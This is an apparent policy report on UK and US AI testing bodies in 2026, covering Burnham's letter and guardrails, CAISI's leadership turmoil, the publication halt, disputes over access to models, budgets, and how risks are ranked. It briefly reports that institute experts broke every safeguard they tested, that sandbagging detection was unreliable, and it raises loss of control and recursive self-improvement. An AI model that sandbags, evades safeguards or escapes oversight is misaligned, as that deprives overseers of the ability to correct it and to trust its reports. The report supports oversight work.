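Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026. On 29 November the institute's directors wrote to him about the growing risks of AI, and the institute published the letter the next day (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham read part of it to the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of the Commons select committees.

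Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell believed that, unless something changed, AI might improve faster than people's ability to supervise and control it, and that serious harm could follow. They added that they "remain highly uncertain". One reason they gave for their concern was that companies increasingly use AI to build their next models. This had brought the prospect of recursive self-improvement closer, in which AI systems develop better ones without human involvement. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes their judgement that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", with "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems".

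IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* described the directors as highly uncertain about the pace of progress. But the uncertainty in the sentence Burnham read out applies to the whole prediction, including whether oversight will fall behind.

The statement about current techniques is well founded, because by December 2025 the institute's experts had broken every safeguard they tested, and its methods for catching sandbagging were unreliable. The central warning has less support. It compares how fast dangerous capabilities and oversight are improving, and although the institute's cyber results show that at least one such capability is growing quickly, it has published no doubling time for oversight. The closest measure is the effort needed for a jailbreak, which improved from ten minutes to seven hours. Without a direct measure of oversight's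 progress, "highly uncertain" seems about right.

Burnham was less hesitant and told the committee that the world was at a "tipping point" (WSOC-TV, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). He also said that AI tools had enabled a recent cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, though investigators had not established who was responsible. The NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Organisations may have become quicker to suspect AI, so reports could have grown faster than attacks.

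10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails that Burnham wants governments to agree:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents, so that governments and the public know about them.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, built for purposes such as science and medicine and kept away from bad actors.

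Burnham hopes to turn these into a "Manchester Compact" at the G20 summit that Britain will host on 27 and 28 November 2027. UK AISI is to publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham also offered other countries the institute's expertise and announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

The guardrails are a diplomatic proposal for keeping control of AI systems, and would not bind developers unless governments turned them into law. For now Burnham has asked companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation by the institute, which they can decline. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Burnham promised to pass, deals with the security of essential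 services, data centres and IT providers, not with control of AI systems.

The letter is good evidence that the new name did not stop the institute from working on loss of control or warning ministers about it. Kyle had already raised the subject with Onwurah in February 2025, and the institute had kept testing for it. Burnham gave it more prominence by putting it first and mentioning bad actors only at the end of his fourth guardrail.

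None of his guardrails mentions bias or discrimination, so they did not restore everything the institute had covered in 2023. Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter and used the warning to support a policy he announced the same day, so the letter does not show that the institute would contradict the government in public.

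## Funding, leadership and access to models in 2026

When UK AISI's directors wrote to Andy Burnham in November 2026, the American centre had lost two directors since April and had only an acting one. White House officials had told it in June to stop publishing its assessments of AI models, and its budget was about an eighth of UK AISI's. UK AISI had money and the prime minister's attention, but in September it did not get early access to at least one leading American model, and the White House had asked developers to hold back others. Both governments now regarded frontier models as a matter of national security, which made the two bodies' work more important and gave more powerful officials a reason to control it.

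### Two directors in four months

Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at Anthropic, took charge of CAISI in April 2026. He held the post for four days, according to a letter by Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House forced Burns out after realising where he had worked. The administration was in a dispute with Anthropic at the time.

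Few people know how to test a frontier model, and many of them have worked for a company that builds one. If a past job at Anthropic rules a candidate out, the centre will find it harder to hire a director who understands the tests.

The next director, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and had earlier worked at the Office of Naval Research, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. He left in July, and the administration did not explain why. MeriTalk and NDTV describe a resignation, while Khanna cited reports that the White House had ousted him as well.

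Arvind Raman, the director of NIST and a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became acting director. In November he was still doing both jobs.

### The June order and the halt in publication

On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It begins with a refusal to stifle innovation through "overly burdensome regulation", but it also created a new kind of government testing. A letter in the Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) summarises the arrangement. The Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would develop a classified process for measuring what advanced models can do in cyber attacks. They would also decide how capable a model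 must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

CAISI was not one of the three bodies in charge. Biden had divided cyber testing between the US AISI and the NSA, with the NSA doing the classified part. Trump's order strengthened the classified part, and cyber was the subject CAISI had tested most often.

The following week, the Wall Street Journal reported that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the administration implemented the order. The report, which Hindustan Times republished as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said CAISI was still testing models and working with other agencies. They also said that in May the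 White House had made CAISI take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company.

A temporary halt is defensible when a government is about to decide which results to classify, but the Journal's sources also described a struggle over who would control testing. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pushed to give security more weight in model evaluation. Some officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, worried that overzealous testing by anyone would slow new products.

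OpenAI sided with CAISI and had called for it to have more resources and responsibilities. This support may well have been sincere, but OpenAI also had an interest in the outcome. CAISI was a civilian agency that worked with companies by agreement, whereas national security officials might judge a model too risky to release on schedule.

The halt was also less complete than the early reports suggested. NIST later published evaluations of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, and the centre's work on chemistry and AI incidents came out in October. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) overstated the halt when it reported on 8 November that the centre had "stopped publishing research".

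All three evaluations, like the earlier ones, were of Chinese models, so outsiders cannot tell what the halt suppressed. The administration may have made exceptions for Chinese models, or relaxed the halt altogether, without announcing it.

Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser about the halt on 30 June, although the Associated Press dates Congress's questions about it to August. He accepted that the NSA had a role and asked the two officials to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that published results help other researchers, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

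Khanna wrote to Lutnick on 13 August, asking him to explain the two directors' departures, the missing announcement and the halt by 1 September. His main complaint was that CAISI no longer published results on Chinese propaganda and censorship. The halt is unlikely to have started this, because CAISI had already left the subject out of its May report on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Budd and Khanna both used Chinese models as their examples, and neither asked specifically for results on American models, which their constituents are more likely to use. As in February 2025, the centre's supporters in Washington defended it mostly by saying it helps the US compete with China.

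### The bill to put the centre into law

No statute requires the Commerce Department to keep the centre, so the commerce secretary can presumably close it as well as rename it. On 25 June the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would establish the centre in law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would also rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Committee members from both parties thus supported making the centre permanent without restoring "safety" to its name.

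The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to appropriate the centre's money each year. Obernolte called his own bill's figure "insufficient". He proposed amendments to raise it to $100 million a year and remove the bill's cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire, then withdrew both. He said it was not yet possible to know how much money or how many experts the centre needed. Brian Babin, the committee's chairman, also wanted a higher sum but did not want the amount to endanger the bill.

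Establishing the centre in law would make it harder to abolish. It would do less to solve the problems of 2026, because the president's staff could still press a director to resign or ask the centre not to publish. To prevent that, Congress would also have to give the director a fixed term or require the centre to publish results that are safe to release.

### The name CAISSI

The centre's second new name came from "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", an executive order that Trump signed on 29 September. The order tells federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI" wherever the law permits. According to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, it leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) quotes Trump's reason for the change, that the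 new term better captures the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities".

CAISI then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Press accounts of the order do not mention the centre, but the order is enough to explain the new name. It applies to agencies' websites and reports, and the centre could hardly have complied while keeping "AI" in its title.

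According to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, Trump defined "superintelligence" (SI) as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence. That includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals people have set, such as a program that recommends films. Researchers normally use the term much more narrowly, for a hypothetical system that surpasses people at every intellectual task. The centre's name therefore does not mean that it has begun to study machines more capable than people.

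The centre's mission seems to have stayed the same. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats Lutnick's June 2025 description of the centre's role but applies it to "commercial SI systems".

The centre's name may not last. Trump's order covers non-statutory documents, so if Congress passed Obernolte's bill as the committee approved it, the centre's legal name would include "AI" again. Trump also asked his science adviser to propose a definition of "Super Intelligence" for Congress to put into law, which could also affect the name.

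### Reporting to the White House

On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the White House was overseeing the centre more closely than its place in the Commerce Department suggested. Two former officials told the AP that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which the article does not identify. The officials spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI.

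Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicise decisions on anything from cybersecurity to bioweapons, and that officials might change or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in such institutions. Others thought closeness to the president could make the centre more prominent and perhaps better funded.

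CAISI had been losing influence while at a distance from officials, which strengthens the case that working more closely with them would give it more. The White House gave it no lead role in the June order and left it out of the part of a national security memorandum that dealt with AI threats. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, an initiative to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities. The Commerce Department took part, but NDTV noted that CAISI was absent. If officials consulted the centre early, it might at least learn of such plans before they were final.

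A new reporting line is less likely to bring the centre more money. The president can ask for a larger budget, but Congress decides whether to provide it, and many of its members already supported the centre without the change.

CAISI never had much legal independence to lose. It belongs to a department whose head serves the president, and the White House had removed a director within days and restricted publication months before this report. As part of NIST, though, CAISI had some distance from politics and had been able to publish results that were awkward for Lutnick, such as those on DeepSeek V4's cost. An informal arrangement makes it harder to check whether such results are still published. A formal order would at least have specified who could change a report and at what stage.

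The Associated Press gave no example of an altered finding. The critics are describing a risk, but the events of June make it a reasonable concern.

By then Trump had also created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members included Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that these appointments framed model safety as a matter for executive discretion and secrecy, overshadowing risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. Secrecy is much easier to justify for a report that would teach readers to make a weapon than for a test of whether a chatbot treats its users fairly.

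Logan Koepke of Upturn, a non-profit that works on civil rights and technology, asked what government testing was for if the largest companies were supposed to set up their own evaluations or hire outside firms. One answer is that a company can restrict an outside evaluator's access or end its contract. But developers can also withhold models from CAISI, so the government's advantage over outside evaluators is mostly political pressure and classified knowledge.

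### What the two bodies could spend

The Associated Press put the American centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about one eighth of UK AISI's annual budget, which would therefore be about $80 million. The table gives the period for each sum.

| Body | Sum | Period | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US centre | Up to $10 million | Fiscal year 2026, October 2025 to September 2026 | Appropriated by Congress |
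| US centre | $20 million a year | Fiscal years 2027 to 2032 | Authorisation in the House committee's bill |
| US centre | $100 million a year | Proposed as a higher annual level in the same bill | Amendment withdrawn |
| UK AISI | About $80 million | One year, not specified | Calculated from the Associated Press ratio |
| UK AISI | £120 million, additional | Number of years not reported | Announced on 24 October 2026 |

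The £120 million was part of a package announced four days before the British budget. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* adds that a new national AI Biosecurity Lab would receive a separate £100 million.

The yearly increase in the institute's budget depends on how many years the new money covers. At the exchange rate TIME used in January 2025, about $1.27 to the pound, the institute's $80 million budget is about £63 million. Receiving all £120 million in one year would nearly triple that budget. Spread over four years, the money would add £30 million a year, an increase of about half. That is about $38 million a year, still nearly four times the American centre's whole allocation.

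The comparison understates US spending on model testing, because the NSA and the Energy Department's laboratories also test models and their spending is not included in the $10 million. UK AISI's budget also covers outside research on alignment as well as its own evaluations. Still, the American centre had more duties and far less money.

### The White House request of September 2026

UK AISI's larger budget did not guarantee it access to unreleased models. On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross leads, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

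A senior American official told Politico that the administration wanted to make sure US systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. That is sensible if a model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, because the US government would want to repair its own systems before more people had access. But it doesn't explain why an allied testing body was a particular danger, or why both governments couldn't test a model at the same time.

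The official also said the request applied "because they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Bloomberg, in a report carried by Business Standard, called the request a change of policy. UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, which fits the official's account only if American testers had finished testing the model first or the administration had made an exception.

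UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, described the institute's access to both companies' models in a letter to a parliamentary committee earlier in September. Mint reports that he cited the Astra test and acknowledged that the institute did not have Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had told the institute that no organisation outside the United States had the model. In its public announcement, the company said it was working with the US government to give more partners access.

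There is less evidence about other models. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the journalist Ross Kelly (2026) linked these releases to the White House request and described Opus 5.5 as the second model Anthropic had kept from the institute that month. Neither company answered his questions, and British ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access.

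| Model | Developer | UK AISI's access |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Tested before release |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | None in September; available only to US organisations |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Reportedly none before release; not confirmed |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | Reportedly none before release; not confirmed |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | Under evaluation by 12 October |

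UK AISI could presumably still test the models of 22 September once they were on sale. It would have lost time, and possibly access to the versions with weaker safeguards that developers sometimes give official testers. Mythos 5.1 was more serious because even paying customers in Britain could not use it.

Politico's report came at an awkward time for Burnham, who had met Trump in New York two days earlier and had used his trip to the United Nations to present Britain as an "honest broker" in AI. In a statement, the government said UK AISI continued to work closely with the American government and the companies, but it did not confirm or deny the request.

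### How access returned

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister (relayed in LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*). In a speech in London the next day, Narayan confirmed that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models. He named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, so it is unclear whether the institute had also received Mythos 5.1.

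Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that access returned after 17 days, which is the interval between the Politico and Telegraph reports. Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute before the first report, so the interruption was longer for that model.

Most of what is known about the reasons for the reversal comes from the British side. Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles III with bringing ministers and technology executives together (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment when Reuters asked about the change. Trump's task force had just told developers they must report security incidents, and Reuters saw signs of a softer American position on safety in general (*US reverses course on Britain's testing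 of AI models, Telegraph says*, 2026).

Asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said Britain had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" when it relied on another country's technology. He was confident the institute could test the current generation of models, but made no promises about later ones.

### What a legal right of access could change

UK AISI's access to models was vulnerable because developers could decline to share them, and the American government could ask developers to withhold them. A company has little reason to refuse a White House request for the sake of a voluntary agreement with a smaller country, especially when its own government can restrict its sales.

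On 12 June the Commerce Department used export control law to require a licence for the public distribution of a frontier model. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from the Office of Representative Liccardo, connects this action with Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* reports that the department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to both models. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone within hours. Lutnick lifted the restrictions almost three weeks later.

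The move toward security probably made this kind of dispute more likely. Officials who think of a model as a possible weapon, rather than a tool for writing to customers, tend to see early access for a foreign government, even a close ally, as similar to sharing military technology. Kyle and Lutnick had both encouraged people to think of frontier models in roughly this way. UK AISI's published cyber results supported that view and may have helped persuade US officials that the newest models needed guarding.

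Parliament could give the institute a legal right to test models before developers offer them in Britain. Developers could then no longer refuse simply because they preferred to, and they could answer an informal request from Washington by saying that British law required the testing. On the public evidence, the September request was informal, so such a right might have helped.

It would have helped much less against a formal order like the one in June. Britain would have required Anthropic to hand over a model while the United States forbade it, and an American company with its staff and computers in the United States would almost certainly obey the American order. Britain could fine the company or keep the model off its market, but some of the harm would then fall on British customers.

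A rule tied to the British market would not have covered Mythos 5.1 either, because Anthropic was not offering that model in Britain. Parliament could write a wider law that covered any developer doing business in the country, whatever it sold there. But such a law would be harder to enforce and would probably annoy the Trump administration, which opposes foreign regulation of American technology.

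A law also cannot easily compel good cooperation. Testers learn more when a developer's engineers answer questions, supply enough computing power and switch off safeguards for some tests. Parliament could require some of this, but a reluctant company could do the minimum. The strongest argument for the voluntary system is that developers have often given UK AISI more than a cautious legal department would allow. Narayan relied on a version of this argument in February, but events in September showed that this access also depends on American permission. A statutory right of access would solve part of the problem, but the rest would still depend on diplomacy.

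Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to depend less on early access to AI models. They propose that it help build a British industry of private AI evaluators and lead research on subjects such as verifying what AI agents have done. This work would be useful whether or not the White House approved, but ministers could not use it to find out what the next American model can do before its release.

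### The international network

In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The old title no longer suited its British and American members, which had both dropped "safety" from their own names. The new one describes methods and leaves open which risks members should study, so governments worried about discrimination and those worried about hackers can both belong without settling their differences.

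Practical cooperation continued through the disputes of 2026. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that several national institutes, including the American one, use Inspect, UK AISI's free software for running evaluations. Because the software is open source, anyone can keep using it even if governments quarrel.

The British and American testers also published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July, a month after White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing and two months before the request to withhold models from Britain. They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations. The two governments could cooperate more easily on Kimi K3 than on Mythos 5.1 because Kimi K3's developer was Chinese and had released it to the public, so neither government needed the other's permission to test it.

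## How a security mandate ranks AI risks

Neither the British nor the American government has published a method for deciding which AI risks its testing body should study first. But Kyle and Lutnick each named some risks, left out others and gave reasons, and their choices suggest four tests that a risk needs to pass. These tests are an interpretation, since no official text lists the four together, gives them weights or scores a risk against them. They still help show where the two mandates disagree and which subjects a security institute is likely to neglect even if no minister excludes them.

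### Four tests implied by the official texts

- Severity at national scale. Kyle wrote to Onwurah about "the most serious risks", and Lutnick told CAISI to evaluate capabilities that may threaten national security.
- A hostile actor. In the UK government's press release, Kyle promised to protect citizens from people who would turn AI against them. Lutnick, in the U.S. Department of Commerce's statement, gave CAISI several duties concerning "adversary" systems.
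- Harm that testing can demonstrate. "Demonstrable risks" is Lutnick's phrase. Kyle had no equivalent, but Kyle told the Munich conference that the government could run "scientifically informed tests" of what new models can do.
- Knowledge that the state holds and companies lack. The UK government argued in 2023 that only governments can run evaluations that bear on national security. Kyle's partnerships with the defence laboratory and the NCSC rest on the same idea, as do Lutnick's with the intelligence agencies.

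The AI Security Institute's research agenda is the closest thing to an official method for ranking AI risks. The institute prioritizes severe harms and risks that the most advanced AI makes worse, and it considers whether a government body is the best one to deliver a solution. It gives no weights or scores, and it expects its list of risks to change as it learns more about their severity and prevalence.

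Other organisations have published scoring methods. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts to estimate how likely the harm from each of 24 risks was to reach each of five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists the ten areas of harm considered, including physical harm, financial loss, privacy and differential treatment.

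Experts can score security threats too. An exercise described in The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* asked experts how likely each threat was to cause more than nine deaths or $20 million in losses within five years. In *Expert Survey*, by the American think tank IAPS, 53 experts rated areas of technical research by importance and tractability (how much progress researchers could expect to make).

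Expert scores can be wrong, but readers can point to the ones they dispute. Critics of Kyle's decision have to guess whether bias ranked low because officials thought the harm was small or because they thought addressing it was someone else's job.

### Six risks under the two mandates

Cyberattacks pass all four tests under either government's wording. They can disrupt a whole country, they have an attacker by definition, testers can measure a model's skill on simulated networks, and intelligence agencies know things about real attacks that AI companies don't. Help with chemical or biological weapons passes almost as easily, but it is harder to demonstrate. Nobody can responsibly test whether a model helps someone build a working weapon, so testers use harmless substitutes. Both governments named the subject anyway, presumably because the possible harm is so great.

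The governments disagree about fraud and child sexual abuse material because Kyle, unlike Lutnick, counted harm to citizens as well as to the state. A single fraud may ruin a family without threatening the country, although the total harm from fraud can be very large.

Political persuasion is easy to measure, but only some of it involves a hostile actor. UK AISI studies it under the heading of human influence, which also covers subtle influence for "commercial or political ends" and one-sided emotional bonds with chatbots. In June 2026 the institute added a benchmark that tests whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when users ask, in five languages and in both text and speech. This work goes well beyond hostile actors, since a company with no hostile intent can also build a chatbot that hides its identity. Lutnick's wording covers influence only when it arises from adversaries' systems,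 so it would exclude an American model that persuaded voters just as well for a domestic campaign.

Discriminatory automated decisions fall outside both mandates. The absence of an attacker does not seem to explain this, because Kyle included loss of control, which need not involve an attacker either. Discrimination is also easier to demonstrate. A tester can give a model two job applications that differ only in the applicant's name. Nobody can stage a real loss of control, so testers can only check for some of the abilities it would require.

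Under the British wording, the deciding test is probably how severe the worst case would be. Suppose a biased benefits system costs a million people £100 each every year, and an AI system has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing £100 billion of damage. The expected loss is £100 million a year in both cases. An official who ranks risks by their worst outcome will rank the second far higher, while one who ranks them by the harm already done will put the biased system first. Kyle's other reason for excluding bias was that scientists are not politicians. This amounts to a fifth test, unrelated to the size of the risk, which he applied only to bias and speech.

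Under Lutnick's wording, demonstration seems to decide the case of loss of control, which the centre approached only later, through its guidance on incidents.

| Risk | Severe for the nation? | Hostile actor? | Can tests show it? | Does the state know more than companies? | UK | US | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Included | Included | Passes all four |
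| Help with chemical or biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Included | Included | Severity |
| AI-enabled fraud and abuse material | In total, yes | Yes | Yes | Partly, through the police | Included | Not named | Severity: harm to citizens or to the state |
| Political persuasion | Disputed | Sometimes | Yes | Little | Included, as human influence | Adversaries' models only | Hostile actor |
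| Discriminatory automated decisions | In total, possibly | No | Yes | Little | Excluded | Not named | Severity in the UK, hostile actor in the US |
| Loss of control | In the worst case, yes | Not necessarily | Partly | Little | Included | Not named; partly covered since October 2026 | Severity in the UK, demonstration in the US |

The three disagreements come from different ideas of what security protects. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) analysed which words appear near one another in official texts from the United States, the European Union and China between 2023 and 2025. They concluded that the three governments use the same vocabulary for different things. They did not study Britain, but "security" also seems to have meant different things to Kyle, who included a pensioner's savings, and Lutnick, who included America's lead over China.

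### The case for a narrow mandate

The most practical argument concerns staff. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call UK AISI's technical staff its most critical asset and warn against overstretching them. They want the institute to work where it adds something unique, and not to start funding research or running AI projects for the public sector. Few people can find a new weakness in a frontier model's safeguards, and working on other subjects leaves them less time to do so.

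This is a good reason to keep those people on security, but a weaker reason to exclude bias, which needs different skills. The institute already employs social scientists who run large experiments. Once it has a model to test, adding a set of questions about unequal treatment would probably cost little compared with a cyber range. Cavanaugh and Camilleri are also open to changing the present remit. They acknowledge that their plan for a British evaluation industry would require a conscious political decision to widen it.

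A second reason is access to classified knowledge. An academic can study unfair lending but can't ask an intelligence agency which steps in making a nerve agent most amateurs fail at. A government with one small institute should arguably give it the work that only a government can do. The reply is that UK AISI also has early access to unreleased models, which is rare too and is as useful for studying discrimination as for studying hacking.

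Kyle's own argument was that an institute scoring chatbots for bias will anger somebody, and ministers may then cut its budget or interfere with its weapons research. But both bodies have worked on political speech even under a security mandate. CAISI has tested models for Chinese state narratives, and the British institute has studied persuasion.

The argument that a security mandate helps an institute survive has the most historical support. A Conservative prime minister founded UK AISI and two Labour ones have kept it, and its GOV.UK page now lists it as part of the Cabinet Office, close to the centre of government. The American institute survived a change of president, even though the new president cancelled the order behind it. Its defenders in 2025 talked about weapons and China, and they were probably right to, because a body with "equity" in its mission would have been an easy target.

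But a centre can keep its name and staff and still lose its independence. In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence. They propose that private auditors do the testing, with a federal clearinghouse to accredit them, collect fees from industry and choose which auditor examines which company. In their view, independence depends on who appoints and pays the testers, and limiting a centre to a narrow subject does little to protect it. The American centre lost directors and had its publications restricted in 2026, which supports their view. Still, a centre under political pressure can keep testing models, which it could not do if Congress or the president closed it, so the argument from survival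 still has some force.

### The case against it

The simplest objection is that many harms have no attacker. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) calls the British renaming a "potentially dangerous narrowing of focus". It notes that people speak of aviation safety because aircraft can fail, and of airport security because someone may attack. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) makes the same distinction between unintentional failures and deliberate attacks, and adds that the two fields use different methods. A government that hires only people trained to think about attackers may miss unintended failures.

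The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) go further in *What Is AI Safety?*, arguing that AI safety should include any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, and that people should judge each effort on its merits. Work on bias and privacy would then belong to the same field as work on catastrophes.

The best defence of a narrower mandate is that an institute need not cover its whole field, just as a hospital may reasonably specialise. This defence works only if another body covers the remaining risks, and in Britain no regulator tests frontier models for bias before release.

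The British institute has also moved back toward harms that involve no attacker. Its agenda describes societal resilience as a new activity for 2025, the year it was renamed. Its plans include tracking overreliance on AI, changes in the labour market, and instability that might arise when many AI agents interact in a market. So a security institute can study diffuse harms if its leaders read the mandate broadly. Lutnick's text gives CAISI much less room to do this.

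Another worry is that a risk nobody measures will look small. UK AISI can show a minister a steep curve for hacking but has no curve for discrimination. A minister with limited money will probably fund work on hacking, which will make the next chart of it more detailed.

Saeri and colleagues provide some evidence that the unmeasured risks may be large. Their experts put the chance of catastrophic harm above 10 per cent for inequality and unemployment and for the centralisation of power, even if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions. They also put it above 10 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks.

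These figures deserve caution, because the experts gave all 24 risks more than a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would exceed 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71 per cent. The risks overlap, so the combined figure would be lower, but the experts probably used the word "catastrophic" loosely. Their answers are stronger evidence that the neglected subjects should be measured than that they are as dangerous as weapons.

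Scholars of securitisation focus on what security language permits. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde argued in 1998 that an issue becomes a security matter when someone with authority persuades an audience that it threatens the survival of something the audience values. The speaker can then justify measures that ordinary politics would not allow. Their theory does not assume that the threat is false.

In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) analysed 25 American texts by government bodies, technical organisations and news media. They distinguish a threat logic, which identifies an adversary and can justify secrecy and exceptional measures, from a risk logic, which deals with diffuse dangers through precaution and ordinary regulation. They found mostly risk logic in Biden's executive order and think this logic leads to more lasting international cooperation.

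By this distinction, Kyle used both logics, while Lutnick mostly used the language of threats. Neither announced an exceptional measure in 2025, since testing remained voluntary. The theory fits the United States better in 2026, when officials created a classified testing process and briefly restricted a model's distribution. Such secrecy weakens scrutiny because outsiders can't read the results to check them.

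A security mandate gives officials a reason for secrecy, but how much they use it depends on who controls publication. UK AISI has such a mandate and has still published detailed results on what American models can do and how quickly its experts broke the models' safeguards.

The last objection is about whose interests security serves. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) discuss Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found the analysis of nuclear risk. Starr compared two ways of valuing harm. One, which they call societal risk, concerns the chance of an event that kills many people. The other, individual risk, concerns what happens to one person, and counts each further day of suffering as worse than the last. On that scale, disabling one person for a year is worse than disabling 365 people for a day each.

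Starr thought military organisations and autocracies lean too heavily on societal risk, while democracies use a mixture. Khlaaf and Myers West see American AI policy shifting toward the societal scale, with technology companies deciding how much risk is acceptable because elected bodies have not. The choice of scale affects how the six risks rank. If an automated system wrongly denies someone work for a year, the harm is serious on the individual scale but almost nothing on a scale that counts mass casualties.

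Khlaaf (2025), in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition to the UK AI Security Institute*, made a related argument about Britain on the day of the renaming. She expected the government to turn to using frontier AI in defence, and feared that systems would be approved before they were ready, on the basis of superficial checks "under the banner of security". She welcomed the possibility of the institute studying the dangers of such uses, but wanted the evaluations insulated from industry partnerships.

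Her criticism of industry ties is fair, since the government published its agreement with Anthropic the same day. But the institute's published work has mainly concerned attackers' use of AI rather than whether to approve AI for the armed forces, and companies are unlikely to have welcomed its finding that every safeguard it tested had failed. Khlaaf and Myers West are also writing mostly about military systems. Their account of risk scales applies to both institutes, but their charge that developers set the thresholds fits a defence ministry buying an AI system better than it fits UK AISI.

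### What the measurements support

Good evidence supports giving priority to cyber risks. UK AISI estimates that the length of hacking tasks models can complete is doubling within months, and the newest models have exceeded that trend. A government that ignored this because its institute was supposed to study all harms equally would be making a mistake.

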